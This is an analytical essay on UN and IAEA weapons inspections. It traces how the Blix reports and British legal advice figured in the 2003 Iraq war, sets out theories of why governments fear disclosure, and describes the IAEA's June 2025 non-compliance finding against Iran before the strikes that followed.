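The second briefing gave less support to the case for war. Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, said that UNMOVIC had found no banned chemical or biological weapons, "only a small number of empty chemical munitions". He did not rule out that the 1,000 tonnes of missing agent existed, but warned that "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". Nine days earlier the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, had shown the Council satellite pictures as evidence that Iraq was clearing sites before inspectors came. Blix answered that the two pictures of one site, a munitions depot, were taken several weeks apart and that the movement might have been routine. He added that his staff had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq ever knew in advance where they were going.

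UNMOVIC did find one plain violation. Using Iraq's own data, experts it convened agreed unanimously that the Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the 150 kilometres the UN allowed. Iraq disputed the result but began destroying the missiles on 1 March. By 7 March, when Blix told the Council "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," Iraq had scrapped 34 of them.

In his 22 April briefing, *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, Blix (2003) remarked that American patience with inspection seemed to run out at about the time that Iraq became more helpful. He added that he saw no causal link, and supposed that the Iraqis had hurried because they felt time running out. In his 7 March briefing, he had reported that they were digging up a site where they said they had destroyed biological bombs, that they had supplied names of people who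 took part in the destruction, and that seven people had accepted private interviews in the previous week. Inspectors had looked for the mobile laboratories and underground plants that intelligence agencies had described, and had found neither.

Blix then compared this with the immediate, unconditional and active cooperation that the resolution demanded. Iraq had tried to attach conditions but had dropped them. He called its recent steps active, even "proactive", but not "immediate", because they came three or four months late. He thought resolving the main remaining questions would "not take years, nor weeks, but months". Governments could cite the briefing as evidence that Iraq had violated the letter of resolution 1441, or cite the progress and Blix's time estimate to argue for continuing inspections.

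The third document is UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a 173-page paper dated 6 March. It groups about 100 open questions into 29 clusters and gives the background to each cluster, Iraq's account, UNMOVIC's assessment and the steps Iraq could take to settle the matter. An earlier resolution required UNMOVIC to include these steps. UNMOVIC believed the Council had wanted to protect Iraq from "moving of the goalposts", meaning new demands for evidence each time Iraq met the old ones.

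In the paper, UNMOVIC placed the burden of proof on Iraq but wrote that even full answers and extensive inspections might not bring certainty that nothing banned remained. Inspectors had so far detected no banned chemical or biological activity from 1998 to 2002. They added that Iraq could have done a great deal in those four years, since it had once built a biological weapons plant and produced over 27,000 litres of agent in two years.

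### What the two governments took from the reports

The American government had judged Iraq to be in material breach before Blix gave his first briefing of 2003. Powell called Iraq's declaration a material breach in December 2002. UN News' *Security Council voices full backing for work of UN arms inspectors* (2003) reports that in January the American ambassador, John Negroponte, repeated that the declaration's omissions "constitute a further material breach". He said that the inspectors had no duty to provide evidence of disarmament, because that was Iraq's responsibility. He had a point about the burden of proof, which Blix also placed on Iraq. But paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441 used "and" to join omissions to failure to cooperate, and Negroponte treated the omissions alone as a material breach.

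In his speech to the Council on 5 February, Powell quoted Blix's sentence about "genuine acceptance". He also quoted a remark by ElBaradei, the IAEA chief, that Iraq's declaration gave no new information on certain questions outstanding since 1998. He left out ElBaradei's explanation in the next sentence that these questions "do not constitute unresolved disarmament issues", and his conclusion that there was no evidence of a revived programme. After ElBaradei's March report, Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong.

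UNMOVIC wrote its long paper as a list of work still to do, but Tony Blair drew heavily on it on 18 March when he asked the House of Commons to approve a war that would stop that work. He told members that the paper ran to 173 pages and covered 29 areas in which inspectors had been unable to obtain information, and he read from the passages on nerve agent, mustard gas and anthrax. He called it "palpably absurd" to suppose that Saddam had chosen in recent years to destroy his weapons. He did not read out the paper's statement that inspectors had detected no banned chemical or biological activity since 1998.

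On 10 March 2003 a member of parliament asked the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, which part of Security Council Resolution 1441 authorised war. *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of the official British Iraq Inquiry's 2016 report, records that Straw read out paragraph 4 as far as "a further material breach of Iraq's obligations" and stopped just before the words that sent any breach to the Council "for assessment". Those words were the strongest textual support for the view that Britain needed another Council vote.

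### The revival argument

Neither government claimed that resolution 1441 authorised force in so many words. They argued that it brought an old authorisation back to life:

1. In resolution 678 of November 1990, the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to reverse Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, to uphold later resolutions on the subject and to restore peace in the region.
2. In resolution 687 of April 1991, it set the terms of the ceasefire, including disarmament. On the revival view, this suspended the authority to use force without cancelling it.
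3. A sufficiently serious violation of those terms removes the basis of the ceasefire, and the authority in resolution 678 takes effect again.
4. In resolution 1441, the Council found Iraq in material breach but held back the consequences to give it a last chance, and decided in advance what would count as a further breach.
5. Iraq failed to take the chance, and the Council met to consider the situation. States could then use force without another resolution.

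Britain and the United States had already relied on the first three steps when they bombed Iraq in January 1993 and December 1998. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, accepted those steps but admitted that few academic lawyers did.

The two allies also disagreed about who could declare a violation. The Americans held that a breach was an objective fact that each state could assess for itself. Goldsmith knew of no other country that shared this view. Britain had always maintained that, because the Council had set the ceasefire terms, only the Council could judge whether Iraq had broken them seriously enough. Britain therefore had to show that the Council had already made that judgment in resolution 1441.

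In his formal advice to Blair on 7 March, Goldsmith set out two readings. The first was that the Council had decided the matter in advance and its members owed each other only a discussion. The best evidence for this was the word "consider" in paragraph 12, because France and Russia had wanted the Council to "decide" what would happen next and had not got their way. American officials had also told Goldsmith that the French knew what they were accepting, but he noted that Britain had very little evidence of this beyond a couple of telegrams.

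Under the second reading, a report "for assessment" meant that the Council would weigh how serious the breach was and then decide what to do. Mexico and Ireland had said when they voted that force would need a further decision. Goldsmith himself objected that the first reading turned the Council's role into a formality, because two members could go ahead with force even if an overwhelming majority opposed it at the meeting.

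This is a strong objection, because it would be odd for the Council to call a meeting on war and peace whose outcome made no difference. But the rejection of the word "decide" is evidence against it, and the Council's members had agreed to a text they knew the Americans would read their own way. British government lawyers were also divided. Bindman recalls in *Tony Blair and the Iraq war* that Elizabeth Wilmshurst, deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned over the decision to go to war.

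Britain and the United States proposed a second resolution. The draft they circulated on 7 March would have declared that Iraq had failed unless the Council concluded by 17 March that it was cooperating fully and giving up its weapons. Either sponsor could presumably have vetoed such a conclusion, so a good report from Blix would not have been enough to prevent the declaration. The draft never had enough votes to pass, and its sponsors abandoned it on 17 March.

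### From a reasonable case to the better view

Goldsmith's view of the war's legality changed considerably in four months. In November 2002 he told Blair's chief of staff that he was "not at all optimistic" about the legality of war without a second resolution. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blair's office could not be sure until 27 February that he would find any legal basis for it. By then he had spoken to Britain's UN ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, about how diplomats had negotiated the existing resolution, and had visited Washington to hear the American lawyers.

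On 7 March Goldsmith wrote that a second resolution was still "the safest legal course", but that "a reasonable case" existed without one. He cautioned that a court "might well conclude" that the Council had to decide. The case would stand only on "hard evidence of non-compliance and non-cooperation", he wrote, and the views of UNMOVIC and the IAEA would be "highly significant". He told Blair to consider "extremely carefully" whether the evidence was good enough in the light of UNMOVIC's latest reporting. The full advice became public only in April 2005, when the *Guardian* published it as Goldsmith's *Full text* (2005).

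Admiral Boyce, the head of the armed forces, did not think a reasonable legal case was enough to send troops to war. He wanted a yes or no answer on whether the war would be lawful, and a senior government lawyer asked for the same on behalf of civil servants. On 13 March Goldsmith told his officials he had concluded that the "better view" was that Britain needed no second resolution.

Goldsmith later told the Inquiry that he had no new legal argument but had answered a different question, because the soldiers and officials deserved a definite reply. Blair attributed the change to Blix's reports, which he said "indicated quite clearly" that Saddam had not taken his last chance. That is hard to accept as the reason, because Blix had given his last assessment on 7 March, the day of Goldsmith's cautious advice, and it recorded more cooperation than either of the earlier two. Goldsmith's official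 did note on 13 March that Goldsmith thought Iraq's failure "plain", since no member of the Council believed that Iraq had complied, but that had been equally true on 7 March.

With the law settled, Goldsmith needed a finding of fact. On 13 March he and Straw listed material that officials still had to assemble, including any examples of interference that Blix or ElBaradei had reported under paragraph 11. The next day Goldsmith's office wrote to Blair's office that "strong evidence" of Iraq's failure to comply was essential to the legal basis. The letter said that this was a judgment for the prime minister and that Goldsmith would like him to confirm it. On 15 March Blair's private secretary replied that it was "indeed the Prime Minister's unequivocal view" that Iraq was in further material breach. The reply repeated the wording of paragraph 4 and gave no examples.

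At this point the British decision no longer depended on inspection. The Council had set up a procedure in which inspectors would report and governments would assess the report together. Britain relied instead on a one-sentence assurance from its prime minister, who wanted to go to war. The Iraq Inquiry found that senior ministers should have considered the question on formal advice before the Cabinet endorsed the policy. The Cabinet received Goldsmith's short public answer, which did not explain the basis for concluding that Iraq had missed its final opportunity, and never saw the written arguments on both sides.

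The Inquiry did not rule on whether the war was legal. Its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, said when he published the report that the way the government had decided on a legal basis was "far from satisfactory". He also said that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that ministers had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty.

### The letters of 20 March

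Both governments wrote to the Security Council on the day after the first strikes. The letters are the best evidence of what they formally claimed, since neither government could dismiss the wording as careless. In the American letter, circulated by the United Nations as *Letter dated 20 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative* (2003), Negroponte set out the revival argument from resolution 678 onwards and said that Iraq had "clearly committed additional violations". He named none of them, and did not mention UNMOVIC, the IAEA or any of their reports. This fitted the American view that a state could judge a breach for itself.

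In Britain's letter, which bears the same title, Greenstock (2003) wrote that the action followed "a long history of non-cooperation" with UNSCOM, UNMOVIC and the IAEA, and "numerous findings by the Security Council". He cited the Council's findings, as Britain's legal position required, and quoted no inspector. He also overstated the last finding, writing that in resolution 1441 the Council had reiterated that "Iraq's possession of weapons of mass destruction" threatened peace. In the resolution, the Council identified the threat as Iraq's "non-compliance" and the "proliferation" of such weapons. It had not said that Iraq possessed any, and three and a half months of inspections had not shown that it did.

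Neither letter invoked Article 51. Negroponte called the invasion a necessary step "to defend the United States and the international community", but he based his legal case mainly on the Council's earlier resolutions. Goldsmith had already told Blair that self-defence did not apply.

### Whether the reports drove the decision

The United States seems to have used the reports mostly to support a decision it had reached on other grounds. A minute of a Downing Street meeting on 23 July 2002, four months before the first inspection, records the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service saying that people in Washington, where he had recently held talks, now saw military action as inevitable. The minute leaked in 2005. At the same meeting, Blair said that it would make a big difference, politically and legally, if Saddam refused to let inspectors in. Saddam let them in, and the American government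 cited the declaration as a breach before the inspectors had done much work. From then on, its case hardly changed as the reports improved.

Some evidence suggests that war was not inevitable. Blix said in April 2003 that he had never suggested it was a foregone conclusion. President Bush had gone to the Security Council even though some of his advisers did not want to. Wholehearted disclosure by Iraq in December 2002, on the South African model that Blix kept recommending, would have made an invasion much harder to defend, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented one.

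Britain depended on the inspectors' reports more than the United States did. Its troops were already moving in January, but Goldsmith's legal case required evidence of Iraqi non-cooperation, and Blair had to win a parliamentary vote despite a large rebellion in his own party. He quoted UNMOVIC at length and won by 412 to 149. If Blix had told the Council on 7 March that Iraq was cooperating fully, Blair might well have been unable to join the invasion, though the Americans could have gone without him. The reports therefore served mainly to justify the invasion, but their criticisms of Iraq may also have been necessary for Britain to take part.

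Unlike Butler's report in 1998, the inspectors' reports did not determine when the attack came. When Blix last addressed the Council before the governments abandoned diplomacy, he asked for months more to work. On 19 March, the day after his staff left Baghdad, he presented his programme for the next stage of inspections.

American search teams later found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no revived nuclear programme. ElBaradei had been right, and so had Blix in refusing to presume that the missing agents existed, although in April 2003 Blix was still saying that they could. In 2010 he told the Iraq Inquiry that he firmly believed the war had been illegal. But he never claimed that inspection had worked without threats. On 7 March 2003 he had told the Council that Iraq gave his teams far better access than UNSCOM had enjoyed, and that this "may well be due to the strong outside pressure".

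## Why a government may fear disclosure: Iraq's records and the theory

American searchers found no stockpiles in Iraq after the invasion, which raised the question of why a government without banned weapons had done so badly at proving it. Part of the answer is in records that coalition troops captured in 2003. Saddam Hussein routinely recorded his meetings with advisers, so researchers can follow Iraqi leaders as they argued over what to tell the inspectors. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) named their problem in the title of *Cheater's Dilemma*. If Iraq revealed more about its weapons, the UN became less likely to lift sanctions, but if Iraq kept denying, the sanctions also stayed.

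### What Iraq's leaders told each other

In an Oxford talk with almost the same title, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) also used the private archives of Iraqi scientists and UN inspectors. She traced the dilemma to the spring of 1991, when Iraq had a few weeks to declare its weapons programmes. Iraq's senior scientists advised declaring everything, because nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees. But Hussein Kamil, Saddam's powerful son-in-law, decided that Iraq would declare only what it thought outsiders already knew.

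Intelligence officers complained in memos that the cover stories would not last, and they were right. Inspectors soon photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, went to Baghdad and offered the Iraqis an excuse by suggesting that they might have misread the UN's resolution. The Iraqis insisted that they had no nuclear weapons programme, but admitted to it a few days later.

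Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons, and some biological ones, that the inspectors had not found. It destroyed them in secret and began to admit this only in 1992. When inspectors asked why, several officials independently said they had feared an attack if they confessed to more weapons. The officials had an interest in telling a sympathetic story, but their explanation fits what Iraq did. Iraq also destroyed the proof, which is why Blix still could not account for so much in 2003.

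By early 1995 the inspectors had evidence of a biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz wanted to admit it and press for an end to sanctions. Kamil answered that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons within its chemical declarations, so a confession would reopen every file and the sanctions would never end. They compromised, and in July Iraq admitted producing biological agents in large quantities but denied ever putting them into weapons, which few people could believe. Kamil defected to Jordan in August, and Iraq, unsure what he would reveal, handed over the papers it had been hiding. Sceptical members of the Security Council took the new papers as proof that Iraq was always hiding something.

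In 2002 Iraqi officials worried mainly about war. Early that year they considered publishing Iraq's old weapons declarations in newspapers to rebut American and British claims. In letters to one another, they objected that this would expose former suppliers, reveal missile details and break non-proliferation treaties. Braut-Hegghammer found no objection that it would expose a current programme.

When Iraqi officials wrote the declaration that the UN demanded that autumn, they left out historical facts that Iraq had declared before, in case someone used them to justify an invasion. The missing table on bacterial growth media that Blix described in January 2003 may have been one of these omissions. Officials also told staff to let inspectors in even without an Iraqi escort, and never to mention nerve gas in any message. Iraq had no nerve gas, but the inspectors took such precautions as a sign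 that it was cleaning up its sites. According to War on the Rocks, Colin Powell cited intercepted orders to "cleanse" a site as evidence of a cover-up in his speech to the Security Council.

Saddam's government also had trouble getting its own people to cooperate. Ministers spent hours pleading with officials to believe that the order to help inspectors was genuine and that disobeying it would mean war. Some still hid valuable papers, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens. A few hoped to sell them, and others were waiting for the government to fall. Some of Saddam's senior officials did not believe him when he said Iraq had no weapons.

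These records are good evidence that a government can fear disclosure when it has no weapons left, but weaker evidence that an innocent government would. Iraq had tested biological and chemical weapons on political prisoners, and its leaders mentioned the Nuremberg trials when discussing what might happen to them. For most of the 1990s they also worried more about sanctions than about bombing. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the American search for weapons after the invasion, concluded that Saddam planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, so foreign suspicion of him had some basis.

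### The assurance dilemma

Iraq's leaders came to expect punishment whatever they did. In *The Art of Coercion*, Reid Pauly (2025) argues that threats often fail for this reason. A threatened state will give way only if it believes that doing so will spare it the punishment. But the steps that make a threat convincing, such as massing troops on a border, make the promise not to punish a state that gives way less convincing. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. He notes that American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on how scholars count.

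A state may doubt the promise because it faces several demands at once and expects to be punished over the next one. It may also face several governments and doubt that satisfying one will restrain the others. Finally, a concession can reveal something the other side did not know and so invite new threats. This last of Pauly's reasons bears most directly on inspection. In 1991 Aziz thought admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack.

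If Pauly is right, Iraq should have conceded when it saw some hope of sanctions relief, or when it thought the inspectors already knew its secrets. In the book's chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, he finds this pattern through most of the 1990s. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, in the hope that the UN would lift sanctions at once. The sanctions stayed, and the next autumn Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait to force a decision on them. By the end of 1995 his circle had largely given up on relief. Saddam told advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or without them.

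American officials gave Saddam good reason to think so. In March 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In 1998, shortly before he halted inspections, Saddam complained that Iraq had carried out 95 percent of what the UN wanted and that the rest might take another ten years. He assured his advisers that nothing was left, "not even one screw".

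Kamil's defection is a useful test because it suddenly changed what outsiders knew while pressure on Iraq was, if anything, easing. In April 1995 the Security Council had approved a plan to let Iraq sell oil for food and medicine, but Saddam turned it down, and in July he threatened to end all cooperation. Within two weeks of the defection, Iraqi officials had packed their hidden documents into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a real attempt to disclose what Iraq had hidden. At the time, the disclosures mostly convinced Western analysts that Iraq was very good at deceiving them.

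The episode fits Pauly's theory, but it also fits the simpler theory that any cheat who expects an accomplice to talk has a reason to confess first, whether or not he fears that honesty will bring further punishment. The recordings are better evidence for Pauly's theory because Saddam and his advisers repeatedly say in them that concessions will earn them nothing.

The theory does not explain the most important decision here, Iraq's readmission of inspectors in the autumn of 2002. Iraq then had less reason than ever to trust American promises, since President Bush had said in April that he had made up his mind that "Saddam needs to go". Pauly accepts that his theory does not explain the decision, though he adds that Iraq no longer had a programme to give up. In February 2003 an Iraqi official told Blix that war would come whatever either of them did, but other Iraqi officials kept suggesting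 ways to settle the open questions. One of them, Amir al-Saadi, said publicly that they were trying at least not to strengthen the case for war.

Saddam may have been trying to influence governments other than the United States. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Russia and France had assured him that they would block any American proposal for UN military action. He may have hoped that the Security Council would finally promise to lift sanctions if the inspectors found nothing. A state that does not trust its main enemy can still find inspectors useful if their report might persuade undecided governments.

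Pauly and Braut-Hegghammer also disagree about how much of the failure was Iraq's own doing. Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer blames Iraqi mismanagement too much, given how little reason the United States gave Iraq to expect a reward. But a better American promise could not have fixed one problem she documents. An official who has buried centrifuge designs in his garden can ruin his government's declaration even if the government is sincere.

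### Saddam's safety and the transparency-security trade-off

A government may also fear inspectors because they see more than weapons programmes. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argued that Saddam obstructed inspectors in the late 1990s mainly to protect himself. The Special Security Organisation, which had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam, and he lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. In one captured recording, Saddam's officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the government.

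Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use Koblentz's evidence to support a general theory that inspection revealing enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker. They call this the transparency-security trade-off and model it as a bargain between two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other watches.

The watching state needs enough access to make cheating a bad bet. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

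δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

τ is the chance that the watcher detects cheating in any one period, and λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in that period. S is the largest reward the watcher can offer for compliance. G is what the cheat gains by getting the weapon, compared with its position if it is caught and punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. The term in square brackets is the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because the weapon appears or because the attempt fails and the watcher detects it. Cheating is not worthwhile if the expected loss on the left is at least as large as the expected gain on the right, so a larger G requires closer inspection.

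The inspected state needs a limit on access, because if inspectors learn too much about its defences, the watcher may do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. The first condition therefore sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no agreement is possible. If inspectors could learn only whether the state was complying, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two sides would always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

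Coe and Vaynman argue that the minimum inspection needed to reassure Washington was more than Iraq's government could safely accept. American intelligence had missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s, so only very close inspection would have been enough, and it had to include the palaces and the security service. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such places, as the theory predicts. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might be worried about his safety.

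This account is convincing for the 1990s, when the United States eavesdropped through UNSCOM and so gave Saddam good reason to worry. It is much less convincing for the last months before the war, when Iraq opened every site the inspectors asked to see and was invaded anyway. Coe and Vaynman claim that without the trade-off, Iraq could have accepted the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. As evidence that inspections could have settled the matter, they point out that the Iraq Survey Group did so after the invasion. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country, with Saddam and his government's records in American custody, and no government could offer inspectors those conditions and survive.

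Their other cases involve governments with far less to confess than Saddam's. Between the world wars, Britain opposed international inspection of its forces because it would reveal how weak they were. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would learn too much. Both governments were protecting lawful military secrets, so refusing inspection is poor evidence of guilt on its own.

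### Attacks on ambiguous evidence

A state that opens everything to inspectors may still be attacked. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a powerful state may rationally attack a weaker one because it cannot tell whether the weaker state is arming. If the powerful state could see every attempt to build a bomb, it could threaten to attack as soon as one began, and the weaker state would not waste money trying. Because the powerful state cannot see everything, the weaker one may be tempted to try in secret, and the powerful one may attack on suspicion. An attack becomes more likely as information gets worse and as the danger from the new weapon grows relative to the losses expected from a war.

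On their account, the attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders much less willing to accept a small chance of an Iraqi bomb. They wanted incontrovertible evidence that Iraq had disarmed, but the inspection results were ambiguous. They also expected few losses in a war with Iraq. The United States did not invade North Korea, which had an actual nuclear weapons programme but could do enormous damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons.

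Of the theories, this one offers the least hope to a state deciding whether to admit inspectors. An honest government could give inspectors full access and still be attacked because they could not rule out a secret programme. UNMOVIC had acknowledged this limit in Iraq. A government that accepts the argument may conclude that the ability to retaliate would protect it better than a favourable inspection report.

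The theory fits Iraq less well than it first appears to. Debs and Monteiro say that the main American motive was fear of an Iraqi nuclear weapon, but ElBaradei's nuclear findings were the least ambiguous, and Vice-President Cheney dismissed them. The greater ambiguity concerned old chemical and biological weapons, which would have changed the balance of power far less than a nuclear weapon.

The political scientist David Lake raised a related objection on the blog The Duck of Minerva, arguing that practically everyone in the Bush administration was already convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. If so, the administration lacked the uncertainty that the model assumes and that better inspections would have reduced. Historians also disagree about whether weapons were the main motive for the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023) describes a "security school" that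 says they were and a "hegemony school" that says the United States mainly wanted to preserve its dominance. If the hegemony school is right, even a conclusive report might not have prevented the war.

Debs and Monteiro may also undervalue imperfect inspections. A separate post on The Duck of Minerva points out that inspectors usually watch the places where a state could build weapons most cheaply. A state that wanted to cheat would have to build elsewhere at greater expense, which makes its promise not to cheat easier to believe even though the inspectors cannot see everything.

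### A worked example

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how these fears can affect the decision to admit inspectors.

| What the state does | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| Refuses inspectors | 20% |
| Admits them and gets a clean report | 5% |
| Admits them and gets an adverse report | 50% |

Let *p* be the chance of an adverse report. If the state admits inspectors, its overall chance of being attacked is:

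0.05(1 − *p*) + 0.50*p* = 0.05 + 0.45*p*

This risk is below the 20% risk of refusing only if *p* is less than one third. A government should therefore let the inspectors in if it puts the chance of an adverse report at one in four, but not if it puts the chance at one in two.

Now suppose that the inspectors' data help the attacker to choose targets, so that an attack does half as much damage again. The government has to compare expected damage, and admitting inspectors is better only if:

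1.5 × (0.05 + 0.45*p*) < 0.20

The threshold falls to about 18.5%, so the government that put its chance of a bad report at one in four should now refuse inspectors, although that chance has not risen. This is the simplest form of the transparency-security trade-off.

The assurance dilemma affects the 5% chance of attack after a clean report. If the state's enemies are so hostile that a clean report reduces the chance of attack only to 15%, the threshold for *p* is one in seven, even without the extra damage. With the extra damage, admitting inspectors is a mistake at any value of *p*. Even if a clean report were certain, the expected damage would be 1.5 × 0.15, or 0.225, which is worse than the 0.20 from refusing.

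Debs and Monteiro's argument changes what *p* has to include. If a powerful state treats an inconclusive report as an adverse one, an honest government has to count the chance of either. For Iraq's chemical and biological weapons in 2003, one or the other was nearly certain.

The example also suggests why Iraq let inspectors back in despite having so little trust in the United States. If refusing carries a 90% chance of attack and the other numbers stay the same, admitting inspectors is safer whatever they report, even if their data make an attack more damaging. A severe enough threat can therefore lead a government to admit inspectors even when it fears their findings.

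The model leaves out sanctions relief, which was the main thing Iraq wanted from inspections for most of the 1990s. A government that expects relief may accept a higher risk of attack, but Saddam had stopped expecting it by 1998 and so had less reason to accept that risk. The model also treats the 20% as fixed, although refusing inspectors creates suspicion. American officials read Iraq's obstruction as evidence of weapons, so a government that refuses inspectors to protect itself may raise the chance of the attack it fears. A state with a secret programme, however, may want to keep the weapon badly enough to accept more danger. A ruler may also fear a coup more than damage to the country, as Saddam seems to have done when he closed his palaces.

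The calculation also assumes that the government can estimate *p*. Saddam knew that he had ordered the weapons destroyed, but he and his ministers kept asking officials whether any programmes were still running. They could not know what an inspector might find, for example in someone's garden.

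## Iran, June 2025: the Board's resolution and the strikes that followed

In the year before Israel attacked Iran, IAEA inspectors worked throughout the country's declared nuclear industry. The Agency made 493 inspections there in 2024, nearly three quarters of its total for the 32 states that have safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. On 3 June 2025 Iran cited these figures, from the Agency's annual safeguards report, as proof of its cooperation (Iran, 2025). Ten days later Israel began bombing plants that the inspectors had been visiting.

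On 21 November 2024, the Board of Governors asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, to assess whether Iran had kept or used undeclared nuclear material. According to the IAEA, the Board wanted the assessment for its March meeting "or at the latest by spring 2025". Grossi delivered it on 31 May. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel attacked early on 13 June. The United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. A ceasefire ended the fighting two days later.

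All this happened during negotiations. In 2015 Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, but President Trump abandoned that deal in his first term. *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025) recounts that talks on a new deal opened on 12 April 2025, with Oman mediating, and that Trump had indicated he would use force if they failed.

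### The report of 31 May

Grossi's report dealt mostly with events more than twenty years old, at four places that Iran had never declared to the Agency. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) summarised its 22 pages a week later. The Secretariat concluded that Iranians had drilled natural uranium at Lavisan-Shian in 2003 to make neutron sources, the devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb. It also concluded that they had carried out four explosive tests of full-scale implosion systems, which compress a bomb's core, at Marivan that year, and that Varamin had housed a pilot plant for converting uranium. Iran later moved equipment from Varamin to Turquzabad, an open-air warehouse in Tehran, then removed it in 2018, and the inspectors don't know where it went.

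The Agency also could not account for all of the roughly 10 kilograms of uranium metal that Iran had made in undeclared laboratory experiments between 1995 and 2000. The missing uranium might have been used up or mixed with declared material, or it might still be outside safeguards.

Inspectors had visited Marivan, Varamin and Turquzabad in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at all three. On 9 June, in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, Grossi said that Iran had repeatedly failed to answer the Agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible, and had "sought to sanitize the locations". He concluded that the sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that without Iran's help he could not give assurance that its present programme was exclusively peaceful.

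For a government considering war, the most important statement in the IAEA's report was that the Secretariat had "no credible indications of ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear programme", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy*. The Association took this to mean that the IAEA had assessed that Iran was not pursuing a nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors could not go that far, because Iran had kept a long list of things from them.

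Albright and his co-authors objected to the sentence for a different reason. They believed that Iran's crash programme to build a bomb formally ended in 2003 but that the work continued on a smaller scale and was better hidden, so the word "structured" was misleading. If they are right, the Secretariat could truthfully report no structured programme while scattered work continued.

A separate report that Grossi sent to the same meeting contained the most alarming figure, a stockpile of over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*, put the stockpile at enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. No other state without nuclear weapons was producing such material. But safeguards agreements set no limit on enrichment. Iran was making this uranium in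 declared, inspected plants, and the size of the stockpile was known because Iran had let inspectors measure it.

In its reply of 3 June, Iran also pointed out that the Secretariat had concluded, for 2024, that Iran's declared nuclear material "remained in peaceful activities". That conclusion is compatible with the Board's finding nine days later that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The Secretariat's conclusion covered only what Iran had declared, while the Board's finding covered everything Iran should have declared, including the missing uranium.

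Iran's main objections to the report were that the Board had closed the question of Iran's past nuclear work in December 2015, that the evidence came from Israel, and that saboteurs had probably contaminated the sites. The first objection is weak because the inquiry that the Board closed was about weapons research, and Iran still had to account for its nuclear material. Sabotage might explain the uranium particles but not the demolition at Marivan, where, according to Albright and colleagues, Iran hurriedly razed buildings after the inspectors first asked to visit. Iran blamed the demolition on people scavenging for scrap iron.

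Iran complained that the Agency had relied on photographs and documents supplied by Israel, a country that was sabotaging Iran's plants and killing its scientists. If so, when Israel later cited the Board's finding as an independent judgment, it was partly citing its own intelligence. However, the inspectors had collected the uranium particles themselves.

### The vote of 12 June

Governments received conflicting advice on how to respond to the report. Albright and colleagues wanted the Board to find Iran in non-compliance and refer the case to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association agreed that Iran had broken its agreement, but warned that a censure during the talks could provoke Iran into expanding its programme or cooperating less, and so increase the risk of conflict.

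The United States, Britain, France and Germany submitted a resolution anyway. The vote was 19 in favour and three against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso), with 11 abstentions, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. Two of the 35 members did not vote, according to DW.

In paragraph 3 of the resolution, published by the IAEA, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for its "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and sites. In paragraph 4 the Board found that the Agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to weapons. The resolution mentions Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent only in the preamble, as a serious concern, and the Board did not count it as a violation.

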